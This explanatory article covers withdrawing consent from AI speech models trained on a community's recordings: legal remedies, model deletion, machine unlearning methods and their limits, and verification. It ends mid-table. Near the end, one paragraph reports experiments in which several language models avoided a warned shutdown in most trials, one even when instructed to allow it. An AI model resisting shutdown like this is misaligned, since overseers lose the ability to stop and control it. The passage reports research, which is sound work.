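A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant, regardless of what its developer claims. A speech recogniser that outputs only text might pass this test, but a voice generator that can reproduce a recognisable speaker almost certainly wouldn't.

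The opinion concerns unlawful training, so it doesn't settle what happens when someone withdraws valid consent. But whether the model retains personal data matters there too. If version 3 retains personal data about a speaker, storing and running it count as processing. A developer that relied only on her consent would then have to stop both, even though the original training remains lawful. If version 1 is anonymous, the GDPR gives her no right to make the developer stop storing or running it.

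A developer can also have valid consent for one model and none for another. If the speakers agreed to version 1 and the developer secretly used their recordings for version 3, then version 3 lacks consent, but version 1 is lawful until someone withdraws. A regulator could order the deletion of version 3, and the archive would still have version 1 of the recogniser.

Data protection law doesn't cover a people's failure to consent as a group. If all 200 speakers validly consented but their people collectively never did, a regulator would find no GDPR infringement on that ground. The people would have to seek a remedy through a contract, national law on Indigenous rights or cultural heritage, or negotiation.

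### A finished result or a continuing use?

The case for treating a trained model as a finished result starts by comparing it to a published study. A participant can't remove her data from a published study, and its readers don't need her consent. Similarly, the developer completed version 1 with the speaker's permission. Its weights combine what the computer learned from all 200 speakers, much like a statistical summary. A doctor who learned to recognise a rash from one patient can also keep using that knowledge after the patient leaves.

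However, the comparison with papers is weaker than it looks. Melham and colleagues explain that completed research has to remain available so that others can audit the results and check their integrity. A developer could meet this need by keeping a sealed copy of the weights, run only to investigate errors. Running the model for customers serves a different purpose. It may earn the developer money and, in the case of version 3, produce new speech in a voice the speaker's family recognises.

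The comparison with the doctor also leaves out differences in scale and responsibility. She can treat only so many patients and remains responsible for how she uses her knowledge. A developer can sell a model to a company the speakers have never heard of, and that company can run thousands of copies at once.

Stem cell lines are a closer comparison, because they also remain productive after the donor's part is over.

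| | Published paper | Stem cell line | Trained speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the contribution | A finding, usually about a group | Living cells with the donor's genetic material | Weights shaped by all the speakers |
| What further use involves | Reading and citing it | Growing, altering and sharing the cells | Running the model or building another from it |
| Can anyone recall it? | No | Rarely, once other laboratories have it | Only if the developer controls every copy |
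| Can someone replace it without that person's contribution? | Yes, with a new analysis | Yes, with another donor's cells | Yes, with a new training run |

The rules for some stem cell research support keeping a completed product even if a donor later withdraws consent. The *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Stem Cells* set conditions for US government funding of research on cells from donated embryos. Donors must have been able to withdraw until researchers used the embryo to derive the cells, or until nobody kept information linking the embryo to them. They must also have been told beforehand that researchers might keep the cells for many years and that donors wouldn't share in any profits.

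For an AI model, the equivalent cut-off would be the start of training. This rule is clear and would let a developer invest without worrying about later withdrawals. But it suits embryos better than recordings, because researchers can't return an embryo after deriving cells from it, whereas recordings still exist after training and the developer can train a replacement model without some of them. Destroying the list of names also wouldn't stop people from recognising a speaker's synthetic voice.

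The deadline for withdrawing can also pass before a person has had a chance to decide. *Identification and Re-consent of Existing Cord Blood Donors* describes an Australian project to make stem cell lines from blood collected at birth. The mothers gave consent and were responsible for telling their children about it once the children grew up. By then the withdrawal period would be long over, and researchers would find the cells extremely difficult to trace. The same problem would arise if parents allowed a developer to record their children.

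*Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) treats withdrawal as a balance between the donor's autonomy and the scientific usefulness of the cells. Researchers can multiply and adapt the cells, which makes them more useful but also strengthens the case for the donor's autonomy, because one donation can lead to far more than the donor expected.

Scientists can reprogram cells from a stored sample into stem cells, then use them to make miniature organ-like tissues, gene-edited cells or commercial products. In *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) explain that the donor's permission doesn't necessarily cover these new uses, even though the new cells carry the donor's genome. An ethics committee may miss this if it treats the cells as a mere extension of the original sample. Adebamowo and colleagues advise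 researchers to involve the source community early, since nobody can count on recalling a widely distributed cell line.

Adebamowo and colleagues also argue that even if a language model's developer could delete a person's training record, this wouldn't restore her standing to object to how the deployed model behaves. A villager who never recorded anything may have the same objection to version 3 as a speaker who did. If we treated the model as finished, neither could object to what it does next.

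Training is better seen as a finished act, and running the model as a continuing use. This doesn't mean every model must stop whenever one person withdraws. Suppose any of the 200 speakers could shut down the recogniser by withdrawing, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. There would be an 87% chance of a shutdown within the first year.

What happens to existing work should depend on whose consent has ended and how the model uses their data. If one speaker withdraws and the recogniser can't reveal anything about her, the developer could keep running it for the agreed purpose until the next scheduled retraining, which must start without her recordings or the old weights. If version 3 can reproduce her voice, the developer should stop that function immediately. If the people as a whole withdraws, its objection applies to the whole model, so the developer should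 stop running it after any transition they have agreed on.

### What each remedy restores

Some remedies give back control, while others only limit or compensate for a loss. People outside the dispute may also bear some of the burden.

| Remedy | What it restores | Cost to third parties | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of material | Control over samples or recordings | Researchers may lose a useful collection | Withdrawal and wrongdoing |
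| Deletion of the model | Control over further use of what the model learned | Users lose the service | Wrongdoing, or withdrawal by the people after a transition |
| Freeze on new versions | Time to decide before the use expands | Users wait for improvements | Withdrawal, wrongdoing and unresolved disputes |
| Wind-down | Control, after a delay | Users have to find a replacement | Mainly withdrawal |
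| Payment or shared benefits | Money or services | Higher prices, if the developer passes on the cost | Damages for wrongdoing, a share of benefits for agreed use |

#### Returning material to the Havasupai

The Havasupai live in and around the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from tribal members who understood they were contributing to diabetes research. The researchers and their colleagues also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research was particularly painful because it conflicted with the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon.

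The written consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", which was much broader than many donors had understood. Kaaya considers the consent legally valid but morally defective, because the researchers hadn't made clear how they might store, share and reuse the samples. The courts never decided the question. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled with the tribe, agreeing to return the remaining samples, pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and provide other help.

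Returning the blood samples gave the Havasupai control over them, which mattered to people who regarded the blood as part of their relatives' bodies. It also prevented further studies with those samples but couldn't undo the articles already published. The harm to other people was small, although scientists lost access to a rare collection.

A developer could return the recordings and keep a copy, so an agreement should also require it to delete its copies and let an inspector check its backups. With that condition, returning the recordings is an appropriate remedy when consent is withdrawn, as well as after wrongdoing. The people can also use this remedy collectively while respecting an individual speaker's decision to leave her own recordings with an archive.

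#### Deleting models after wrongdoing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and required companies to delete models. Its best-known case was against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

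A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, face data it had derived without users' express consent, and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. If the company had deleted only the photographs, it could have kept the commercial benefit of using them. Deleting the models too removed a reason to break the rules and erase the evidence later.

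The FTC had ordered a similar remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had deceptively obtained personal data from Facebook users. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023, the FTC applied the remedy to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete images and the models developed from them, and the FTC banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. That case also matters to people affected by a system they did not choose to contribute data to.

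In another 2023 case, closer to the speech project, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings for years and failed to honour some parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings, and not use data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products. The last of these terms protects a person's decision to withdraw by stopping further training on her data.

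All these cases involved alleged wrongdoing, so they don't establish that a company must destroy a model because someone withdraws valid consent. Deletion would be harsh on a developer that had kept its promises, on the clinic, which would lose its recogniser overnight, and on the 199 speakers who hadn't withdrawn. It becomes more reasonable when the people itself ends a licence that always provided for deletion, because the developer could account for this when it set its price.

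Even after wrongdoing, a regulator should check who depends on the model. It can consider this because the EDPB's list of proportionality factors isn't exhaustive. A regulator could order the immediate deletion of an unauthorised voice generator but let a clinic use a recogniser for a few more weeks, without letting the developer profit from the delay.

#### Freezing new versions

A freeze during negotiations stops retraining, fine-tuning, copying and sales while existing services continue. If the people later confirm their withdrawal, there will be fewer models and buyers to deal with, but the freeze does not restore anything the speakers have already lost.

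The main drawback of the freeze is that users go without improvements. If the clinic discovers that the recogniser confuses two drug names, a total ban on changes could endanger patients. The freeze should therefore allow safety repairs that don't use the disputed recordings, such as a rule that flags both drug names for a person to check. The developer should report each repair to the council so that it can't use this exception to introduce a new product.

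A freeze suits both withdrawal and suspected wrongdoing. But it is not enough when someone objects to what the existing model does, as with the police using version 1 on tapped calls. In that case, the developer has to stop that use.

#### Winding a service down

If the people withdraws its consent to the speech project, the agreement could build a wind-down around the clinic's six-month notice period:

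| Time after notice | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stops training, voice generation, sales and the admission of new users |
| Within 30 days | Notifies everyone who has a copy and obtains their written confirmation that they will comply |
| Until the end of month 6 | Provides transcription only to the clinic and the archive |
| At the end of month 6 | Stops the service and deletes the recordings and weights, except for one sealed copy if the council agrees |
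| After 12 more months | Deletes the sealed copy, which an independent body has kept for checking old transcripts |

The transcripts are finished results and need separate treatment. Patients may be at risk if the clinic deletes transcripts from their medical records. The people will probably also want its archive to remain searchable. The clinic and the people could both keep their transcripts, but the developer shouldn't be able to use them to train a replacement.

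A wind-down period mainly suits withdrawal from a lawful project, because it respects both the people's decision to withdraw and the developer's reliance on their earlier consent. A developer that never had consent has no comparable claim to six more months. If patients still need that developer's service, the delay should cover only their needs.

The agreement between the developer and the people also can't delay an individual speaker's rights. If the GDPR applies and the developer relied on her consent, it can't keep processing her personal data for six months after she withdraws it just because the council agreed to a wind-down. The developer could keep using an anonymous recogniser, but it would need another legal basis to keep using a model that revealed her identity. It needs to find out which kind of model it has before it promises the clinic six months.

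#### Paying for what cannot be returned

Payment can compensate people for losses that no other remedy can reverse. If strangers have already copied version 3's weights, for example, the developer can't retrieve the speakers' voices, but it can pay the speakers damages and help them respond to fraud. Payment is best suited to cases where the developer did something wrong. A developer that followed the agreement doesn't owe damages merely because someone later changed her mind.

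Shared benefits suit lawful use better. Adebamowo and colleagues list them as a possible safeguard when a community has too little influence over later uses of its data. During a wind-down, the developer could give the people a share of its fees, pay for interpreters at the clinic or hand over software for searching the archive. These benefits would also reduce what the people's own members lose through withdrawal.

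The developer shouldn't be able to override a refusal by paying. If the developer could keep running version 3 for a fee set by a court, the speakers' right to withdraw would become a right to compensation. The developer would want to pay whenever its profits exceeded the fee, even when the speakers would have refused at any price.

The money also has to reach the right party. Paying the people for losing control over its stories doesn't compensate a speaker whose voice someone used in a fraud. The people's own claim would also remain unsettled even if all 200 speakers accepted payment.

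## Can a trained model be made to forget withdrawn data?

The sure way to remove a withdrawn speaker's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without their data, but a large model can take weeks to train, and few developers would retrain after every withdrawal. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation.

### What counts as forgetting

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the computer shuffles the recordings and often starts from random weights. A definition of forgetting therefore has to compare the probabilities of getting each possible model by removing the data's influence and by retraining without the data, rather than requiring the weights to match those of one particular retrained model.

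Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, define exact unlearning in this way. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without person i's data. A removal procedure R is exact if, for every dataset and every person:

R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

Training on a speaker's data and then removing it produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as never using the data.

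Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the two distributions. Its formal version sets a limit on the difference with two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set B of possible models:

Pr[R(D, A(D), i) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₋ᵢ) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. If both numbers are 0, the unlearning is exact.

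*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) calls unlearning with a formal guarantee "certified" and reserves "approximate" for methods that offer only experimental evidence. Certified methods usually add random noise to the weights, which can noticeably reduce the quality of large models. The common methods for language models have no ε or δ, so a speaker who hears that a developer has "unlearned" her data should ask which definition the developer used.

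### From sums to shards

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that in their method, the learning program uses a small number of sums computed from the data instead of the data itself. For example, a spam filter that counts how often each word appears in junk mail can forget a message by subtracting that message's words from its counts. This doesn't work for neural networks, including speech recognisers, because each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones.

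Ginart and colleagues began their work after UK Biobank emailed researchers to say that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on the biobank's data. Ginart and colleagues studied a simpler task than speech recognition, sorting records into groups around central points. One of their two methods rounds off the position of each centre. Removing one record from a large group rarely changes the rounded position, so usually nothing needs to be recomputed. On six datasets, their methods handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than a standard method and produced groups of similar quality.

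In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), a method that also works for neural networks. In the speech project, the developer would divide the 200 speakers into 20 shards, each with ten speakers and 50 hours of recordings. It would train a separate recogniser on each shard and let no information pass between them. Within each shard, it would add the recordings in slices and save the weights before each new slice. When someone used the service, all 20 recognisers would transcribe the speech, and the service would return the most common transcription.

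If a speaker withdraws, the developer retrains only the recogniser for her shard, starting from the weights saved before her slice was added. The other 19 recognisers were not trained on her data, so they can stay as they are.

### How many shards a withdrawal touches

Suppose K withdrawals fall at random on S shards. The chance that one withdrawal misses a given shard is 1 − 1/S, and the chance that all K miss it is (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

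| Withdrawals | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the full training work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 200 | Nearly 20 | Nearly 100% |

The formula treats each withdrawal as a separate draw, so it gives 12.8 shards affected by 20 departing speakers, when the figure would be about 13.2 if each shard held exactly ten speakers. The last row can't refer to whole speakers, since nobody would be left, but it could describe 200 requests to remove single recordings. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

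The table assumes that the developer handles withdrawal requests in batches, for example in its monthly update. If the developer retrained after each request, 20 withdrawals would mean retraining a shard 20 times, about as much work as training everything once.

How the developer divides the recordings among the shards also matters. If it shuffled individual clips instead of keeping each speaker's recordings together, a speaker with 100 clips would have data in about 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, and her withdrawal alone would require almost complete retraining.

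In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 kinds of image, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each small model had seen too few examples of each kind.

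A recogniser trained on only 50 hours of speech might have the same problem. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by adapting a model already trained on public images. With ten shards, accuracy then fell by about four points. The speech developer could do the same with a public audio model trained without any of the people's recordings. Voting would be harder to use in version 3, because it isn't obvious how to combine 20 synthetic voices into one.

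To handle a people's collective withdrawal, the developer should give each people its own shard. Suppose it builds a larger recogniser from the recordings of 20 peoples. If one people withdraws, the developer deletes its shard and the recogniser trained on it, and doesn't have to retrain the other 19. A single speaker's withdrawal would require more retraining, because her shard now holds 1,000 hours instead of 50, so the developer may want to divide each people's shard into smaller ones. The developer would also have to select the right recogniser for each language, because votes from the 19 models not trained on that language would be useless.

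Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea, grouping the data of people who are likely to withdraw. This reduced retraining, but accuracy was 94.4% instead of 95.7%. They warn that people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to leave, and that grouping their data could make its predictions less fair. A developer shouldn't accept worse transcription for a small community in order to make withdrawal easier to handle.

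According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee also requires that the choice of whose data to delete not depend on the models already released. Speakers may well withdraw because of what they heard version 3 do, which would violate this condition. As a remedy, the paper proposes drawing each shard independently of the others, so that a recording may end up in several shards or in none.

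### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a different exact method that uses a single model. During the original training, the developer logs the order of the examples, the random numbers and the size of each adjustment, and saves the weights at intervals. After a person withdraws, the developer goes back to weights saved before that person's data was first used and repeats the rest of the training with blanks in place of that person's examples.

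In one test, Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data used to train a model with almost 2.8 billion weights. The replayed model matched a separately run reference bit for bit. That is strong evidence that the method works at this size, but it may save little computing. Training normally goes through all the speakers on each pass, so a speaker's first recording would appear early and the developer would have to replay nearly everything. The developer would also need logs from the original run, so it can't wait until somebody withdraws to adopt this method.

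### What approximate methods leave behind

Most approximate methods for language models give the finished model a short extra round of training. One method adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. Another trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Researchers often test these methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can leave some of them out when training a second model and be sure that none of its training data mentioned them.

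Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 such models that other researchers had made with eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a deleted author without naming them, and kept only the cases where the model didn't give the name. They translated the model's intermediate calculations into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten highest-ranked words. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never learned about the author. The median was 0.69 on a scale where 0 matches that model and 1 matches the original.

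*BLADE* (2026) compares models' visible outputs, using an AI judge to score the leakage of deleted answers from 0 to 2. The two studies deleted different amounts of data, so the columns below measure different things, and the methods don't always rank in the same order.

| Method | What the extra training does | Models with leftover internal access (Song and colleagues) | Leakage in answers, 0 to 2 (*BLADE*) |
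|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes deleted answers less likely and practises the rest | 85% | 1.50 |
| NPO | Treats deleted answers as ones to avoid | 46% | 1.23 |
| SimNPO | Does the same without comparing the model to its original | 98% | 1.83 |
| RMU | Disturbs the model's internal representation of the deleted material | 83% | 1.59 |

The new method in *BLADE* reduced leakage to 0.01 and preserved the model's other knowledge about as well as competing methods did. But when the researchers trained the model again on the deleted material, both it and the next-best method, PDU, performed worse.

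Making a model forget data can also reduce its other abilities. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making an image model forget one of 100 classes. A model retrained without that class correctly recognised 85.9% of images from the other classes. Accuracy on those images was only 54.0% after reversing the training, and about 83% with several newer methods. Ordinary further training on the other classes gave 86.1%, but the model still recognised 41% of the images it should have forgotten.

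For a model updated monthly, the most important question is whether forgotten knowledge comes back. Song and colleagues trained their models again on some of the deleted authors, then asked about the others. Models that had kept more access to the deleted knowledge recovered it faster and more fully. In the speech project, if 30 speakers withdrew and five later rejoined, training on those five might revive some of what the model had learned from the other 25.

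*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found that after several common unlearning methods, models quickly relearned the deleted data when trained on it again. The paper's own method slowed this relearning but didn't match retraining from scratch without that data.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tests whether deleted knowledge can be recovered through prompts and compression as well as further training. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on a cheaper device. Song and colleagues explain that compression can bring back much of the deleted knowledge by erasing the small adjustments that made the model suppress it. A developer preparing the recogniser for mobile phones could therefore undo a speaker's withdrawal.

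*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes removing four real topics from language models one after another, including the Challenger disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship. After the fourth removal, the model trained with the best method still answered none of the questions about the first three topics, and it answered 12% of those about the fourth. New, deliberately tricky questions raised these rates by at most two percentage points. Later training therefore doesn't always restore what a model has forgotten, but in this experiment it consisted of removing other topics. Adding new recordings of the same language every month would be a harder test.

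*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle images and text forget knowledge from their original training more slowly than knowledge from later fine-tuning. Some of the eight methods it tested barely removed anything, and others ruined the model. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove data from the original training.

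A developer can also remove fine-tuned knowledge more simply, by returning to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Those weights never contained that knowledge, and the model keeps all its older abilities. For example, if the developer made version 3 by fine-tuning version 2 on new recordings from ten speakers, returning to version 2 removes all ten. The developer can then repeat the fine-tuning without the speakers who withdrew, as long as it kept a copy of version 2.

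None of these experiments involved speech, so the percentages might differ for a speech recogniser. Still, the developer shouldn't assume a model is free of a speaker's data just because it no longer repeats what she said. An approximate method is a reasonable stopgap until the next scheduled retraining.

### When other people's data are similar

Even perfect removal may make little noticeable difference. If 40 of the 200 speakers recorded the same flood story and one withdraws, the recogniser can still learn the story's names and phrases from the other 39.

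In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image models on a picture together with altered versions of it, then deleted only the original and retrained from scratch. They could still reconstruct something close to the deleted picture from the retrained model, but not when there had been no altered versions. In tests on language models, they deleted a question and its answer but left paraphrases in the data. Across eight unlearning methods, the models generally answered the deleted question better than when the data had contained no paraphrases.

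A model learns largely the same things from similar examples, so each additional one adds less to what it has learned, and removing one takes away less.

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining from scratch can fail to remove a sample's full influence. Retraining still succeeds by the exact definition, because everything left in the model comes from data that nobody withdrew. The two views differ on what a person may demand. The speaker who leaves can reasonably ask the developer to stop using her telling of the flood story, but the other 39 speakers consented to the use of theirs.

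To strengthen removal, Xu and colleagues suggest deleting the most similar training images along with the chosen one. This would be a poor rule for individual withdrawal, because the developer would have to discard recordings by similar-sounding speakers who wanted to stay, perhaps including the departing speaker's sister.

Withdrawing one speaker's data has the most effect when her contribution is unusual. It may hardly change how the recogniser handles common words, but it could remove the recogniser's coverage of a rare dialect. For version 3, her voice itself is unusual, so retraining without it should make the generator much worse at imitating her, unless the remaining data includes a close relative who sounds the same.

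A people's collective withdrawal is more likely to remove shared knowledge, because it takes out all 40 versions of the story at once. It can still fail if the developer trained on old radio broadcasts or on texts in the people's language from the public internet. The people's agreement should therefore cover every source in their language that the developer uses, including those they didn't supply.

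### Designing for removal

Developers can make withdrawal much easier by planning for it before training. In *FlexOlmo*, the language model with a removable module for each owner's data, each owner starts with a copy of a model trained on public data. The owner freezes that model and trains a new module beside it, so the module learns to work with the public model and, through it, with other owners' modules. To withdraw a dataset, the operator removes its module and the matching entry in the router, which decides which modules handle each piece of text.

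*FlexOlmo* reports that removing the module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but changed its performance little on unrelated tasks. A version with three added modules averaged 47.8 across 24 tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. By that comparison, making the data removable lowered the average score by 3.7 points. Modules also increase the computing needed to run a model, and one version with three active modules needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model.

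The model scored 47.8 after a further round of router training on public data with all the modules in place, and 46.7 without it. An operator that wants strict removal should probably repeat the router training after taking out a module, since the remaining router entries adapted to that module.

Giving each speaker her own module wouldn't be practical because five hours of recordings are far too little to train one. Each *FlexOlmo* module learned from about 50 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

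*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, a system that can forget individual training images. It keeps a memory outside the model's weights, with an entry for each training image. Each entry has a key, which is a numerical summary of the image, and a token, which stores what the system learned specifically from that image. When a user submits a new picture, the system finds the entries with the most similar keys and uses their tokens to help classify it. The operator can make the system forget a training image by deleting its entry, which takes almost no time and requires neither the image nor retraining.

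Laguna and colleagues report that MUNKEY preserves accuracy and outperforms the methods that adjust a finished model, but they acknowledge that it offers no strict formal guarantee. The main weights also learn during training, and nothing forces every trace of an image into its entry. The training only encourages this, by sometimes hiding the image or the token so that the model doesn't rely on just one of them. MUNKEY would also need substantial changes to work with speech.

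Keeping the data in a searchable store, as in the tiered model for US tribes, separates them more cleanly from the trained model. Ginart and colleagues call this approach "lazy" learning because the system waits to do its computing until someone asks a question. This moves computing from training to use, since the system needs the store and has to search it each time.

For the speech project, the store could hold personal names, place names and rare words, which the recogniser would look up while transcribing. Deleting an entry might bring back misspellings of that name but would leave the rest of the service unchanged. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the people's language stays out of the weights. The weights still have to capture its sounds. A voice generator could copy a voice from a stored clip instead of learning it in training. The operator could then delete the clip, but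 anyone with another recording of the speaker could supply that instead.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues suggest another kind of preparation. The developer trains a model on anonymised data, saves a copy, then fine-tunes the model on the original data to improve accuracy. After a withdrawal, the developer fine-tunes the saved copy on the original data of everyone who remains. In one version of the method, the chance of correctly linking a person to a record is at most 1 in k, where the developer chooses k. On four datasets of tables and images, the method balanced accuracy, speed and forgetting better than other methods with guarantees.

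The saved model still contains what it learned from the withdrawn person's anonymised data. That may satisfy an individual concerned about privacy, but not a people that wants its stories back. The method would also be hard to apply to recordings in which the voice identifies the speaker.

### How to verify removal

A speaker who asks for her data to be removed has to trust the developer to do it, as does her community. Bourtoule and colleagues assume the company is honest, and suggest it could increase confidence by publishing its code or letting the authorities audit it.

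Testing the finished model can show that it has not forgotten the withdrawn data. In a membership test, an examiner tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Hendrix and colleagues list one method that reduced a model's accuracy on the forgotten images to zero, yet the model scored 0.994 on such a test, compared with 0.308 for a retrained model. The higher score means that the images could still be identified as training data from the model's behaviour.

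The people's engineer could run similar tests on version 2 with a departed speaker's recordings, if the speaker agreed to let the engineer keep a copy for this purpose. The engineer shouldn't give the test to the developer. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well on their audit, the scores improved, but more of the deleted knowledge came back afterwards.

Examining a finished model can't prove that withdrawn data are gone. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that different datasets can produce nearly identical weights. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the effect of a speaker's recordings and produce a false training history that omits them. Proof has to come from how the developer made the model.

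Wang and colleagues propose that the developer publish a commitment to its dataset and model before anyone withdraws. The commitment keeps the data and model secret, but the developer can't later change what it committed to. After a withdrawal, the developer retrains and issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the new model came from the committed data without the withdrawn records. Participants can check the proof without seeing the model's weights or anyone else's recordings.

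The developer could still cheat by choosing which recordings to process together so that their combined effect imitates that of the missing ones. Wang and colleagues prevent this by selecting the groups with random numbers that outsiders can check. Near-duplicates can still substitute for the withdrawn data whatever the random numbers are. The proposed system looks for and flags them.

An inspection may be more practical for a small people. If the developer kept the logs that Abdullah X describes, an inspector could compare the files' digital fingerprints, confirm that the speaker's recordings were missing and rerun part of the training on the same type of hardware, which should produce exactly the same weights. Abdullah X stresses that the weights alone could never show that the recordings were left out.

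TrustErase trains one model with many numerical keys, called passports, each of which makes the model behave as if it had forgotten a particular class or set of images. It relies on a trusted authority with access to private parts of the model to reconstruct the passport in a released version and check that it is the right one. But the underlying weights don't change, so whoever has the original model still has everything it learned.

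Neither an inspection nor a mathematical proof can rule out a hidden second copy of the recordings or the old model, so the agreement needs penalties for keeping one and protection for employees who report it.

### Copies, imitations and past outputs

All these methods change a model that the developer controls. They don't change downloaded copies of version 3, and they can't make the buyer of version 4 install a corrected model.

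Old copies also create a privacy risk. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, explain that someone who compares a system before and after a deletion may learn more about the deleted data than the original system revealed. For example, if a clan's name disappears from the recogniser's vocabulary the month after one speaker leaves, a neighbour could guess that she had mentioned it. Deletions can also expose people whose data remains. Kaplan and colleagues cite an artificial task in which a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all the remaining data.

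They propose adding carefully measured noise to everything the system releases over time, so that no single addition or deletion has much effect on the whole series of releases. For some simple statistics, this reduces accuracy no more than privacy protection alone does. They don't offer such a method for large neural networks. A speech developer can reduce the risk by removing several speakers in one update and not announcing who left.

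If another company has trained a model on version 3's output, retraining version 3 doesn't change that model either. The definition of exact unlearning doesn't cover this case, because it compares one model with the result of retraining on that model's own training data.

Past outputs, such as archive transcripts and saved synthetic voices, also remain. Training a replacement model on them can bring back some of what the developer had removed.

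## What follows if an AI system must always obey a consent that can be withdrawn?

Removing data deals with what a model has already learned, but consent also has to govern what an AI system does next. The strictest way to enforce this is with a hard constraint, a limit that the system may never break, whatever the benefits.

### A constraint that changes over time

Let C_t be a record of who consents to what at time t, and let A(C_t) be the set of actions that this record allows. The system chooses the most useful action in this set, even if an action outside it would be more useful. Under a soft constraint, acting without consent would only carry a penalty, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

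A one-time approval works like A(C_0), because someone checks consent only at the start. If the people withdraw their consent to voice generation in May, A(C_0) still includes voice generation in June, but A(C_t) doesn't. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a similar change in regulation, where permission to operate would be ongoing and regulators could suspend it after a serious incident or when a system changes beyond its approved scope.

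An AI system can reliably obey a withdrawal of consent only if the record it checks is up to date. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person and may pass parts of them to other agents. If the person revokes consent partway through, another agent may carry on regardless. The speech service should therefore check the record before every job. If it copies the record only once a day, it could act on consent that the person has since withdrawn.

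The same paper suggests hard-coded gates around certain actions, which leave the rest of an agent's reasoning flexible. A gate outside the model could block requests for synthetic voices regardless of what the model had learned.

Instructions given to the model itself may be less dependable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how or why to comply.

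Those were 2025 models solving puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about a speech service in 2026. A developer can test its own system with the method in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks.

### What happens after withdrawal

A(C_t) determines what has to stop, but not what should happen instead. Anthropic's published document on how its Claude models should behave includes seven hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints only restrict actions, so refusing to act always complies with them. For a speech service, refusing to act means halting, which would comply with the people's withdrawal but could harm the clinic's patients who speak only the people's language. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a further requirement from Carey and Everitt, that shutting a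 system down should cause no harm.

| Default | At the clinic | When the withdrawal takes effect | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
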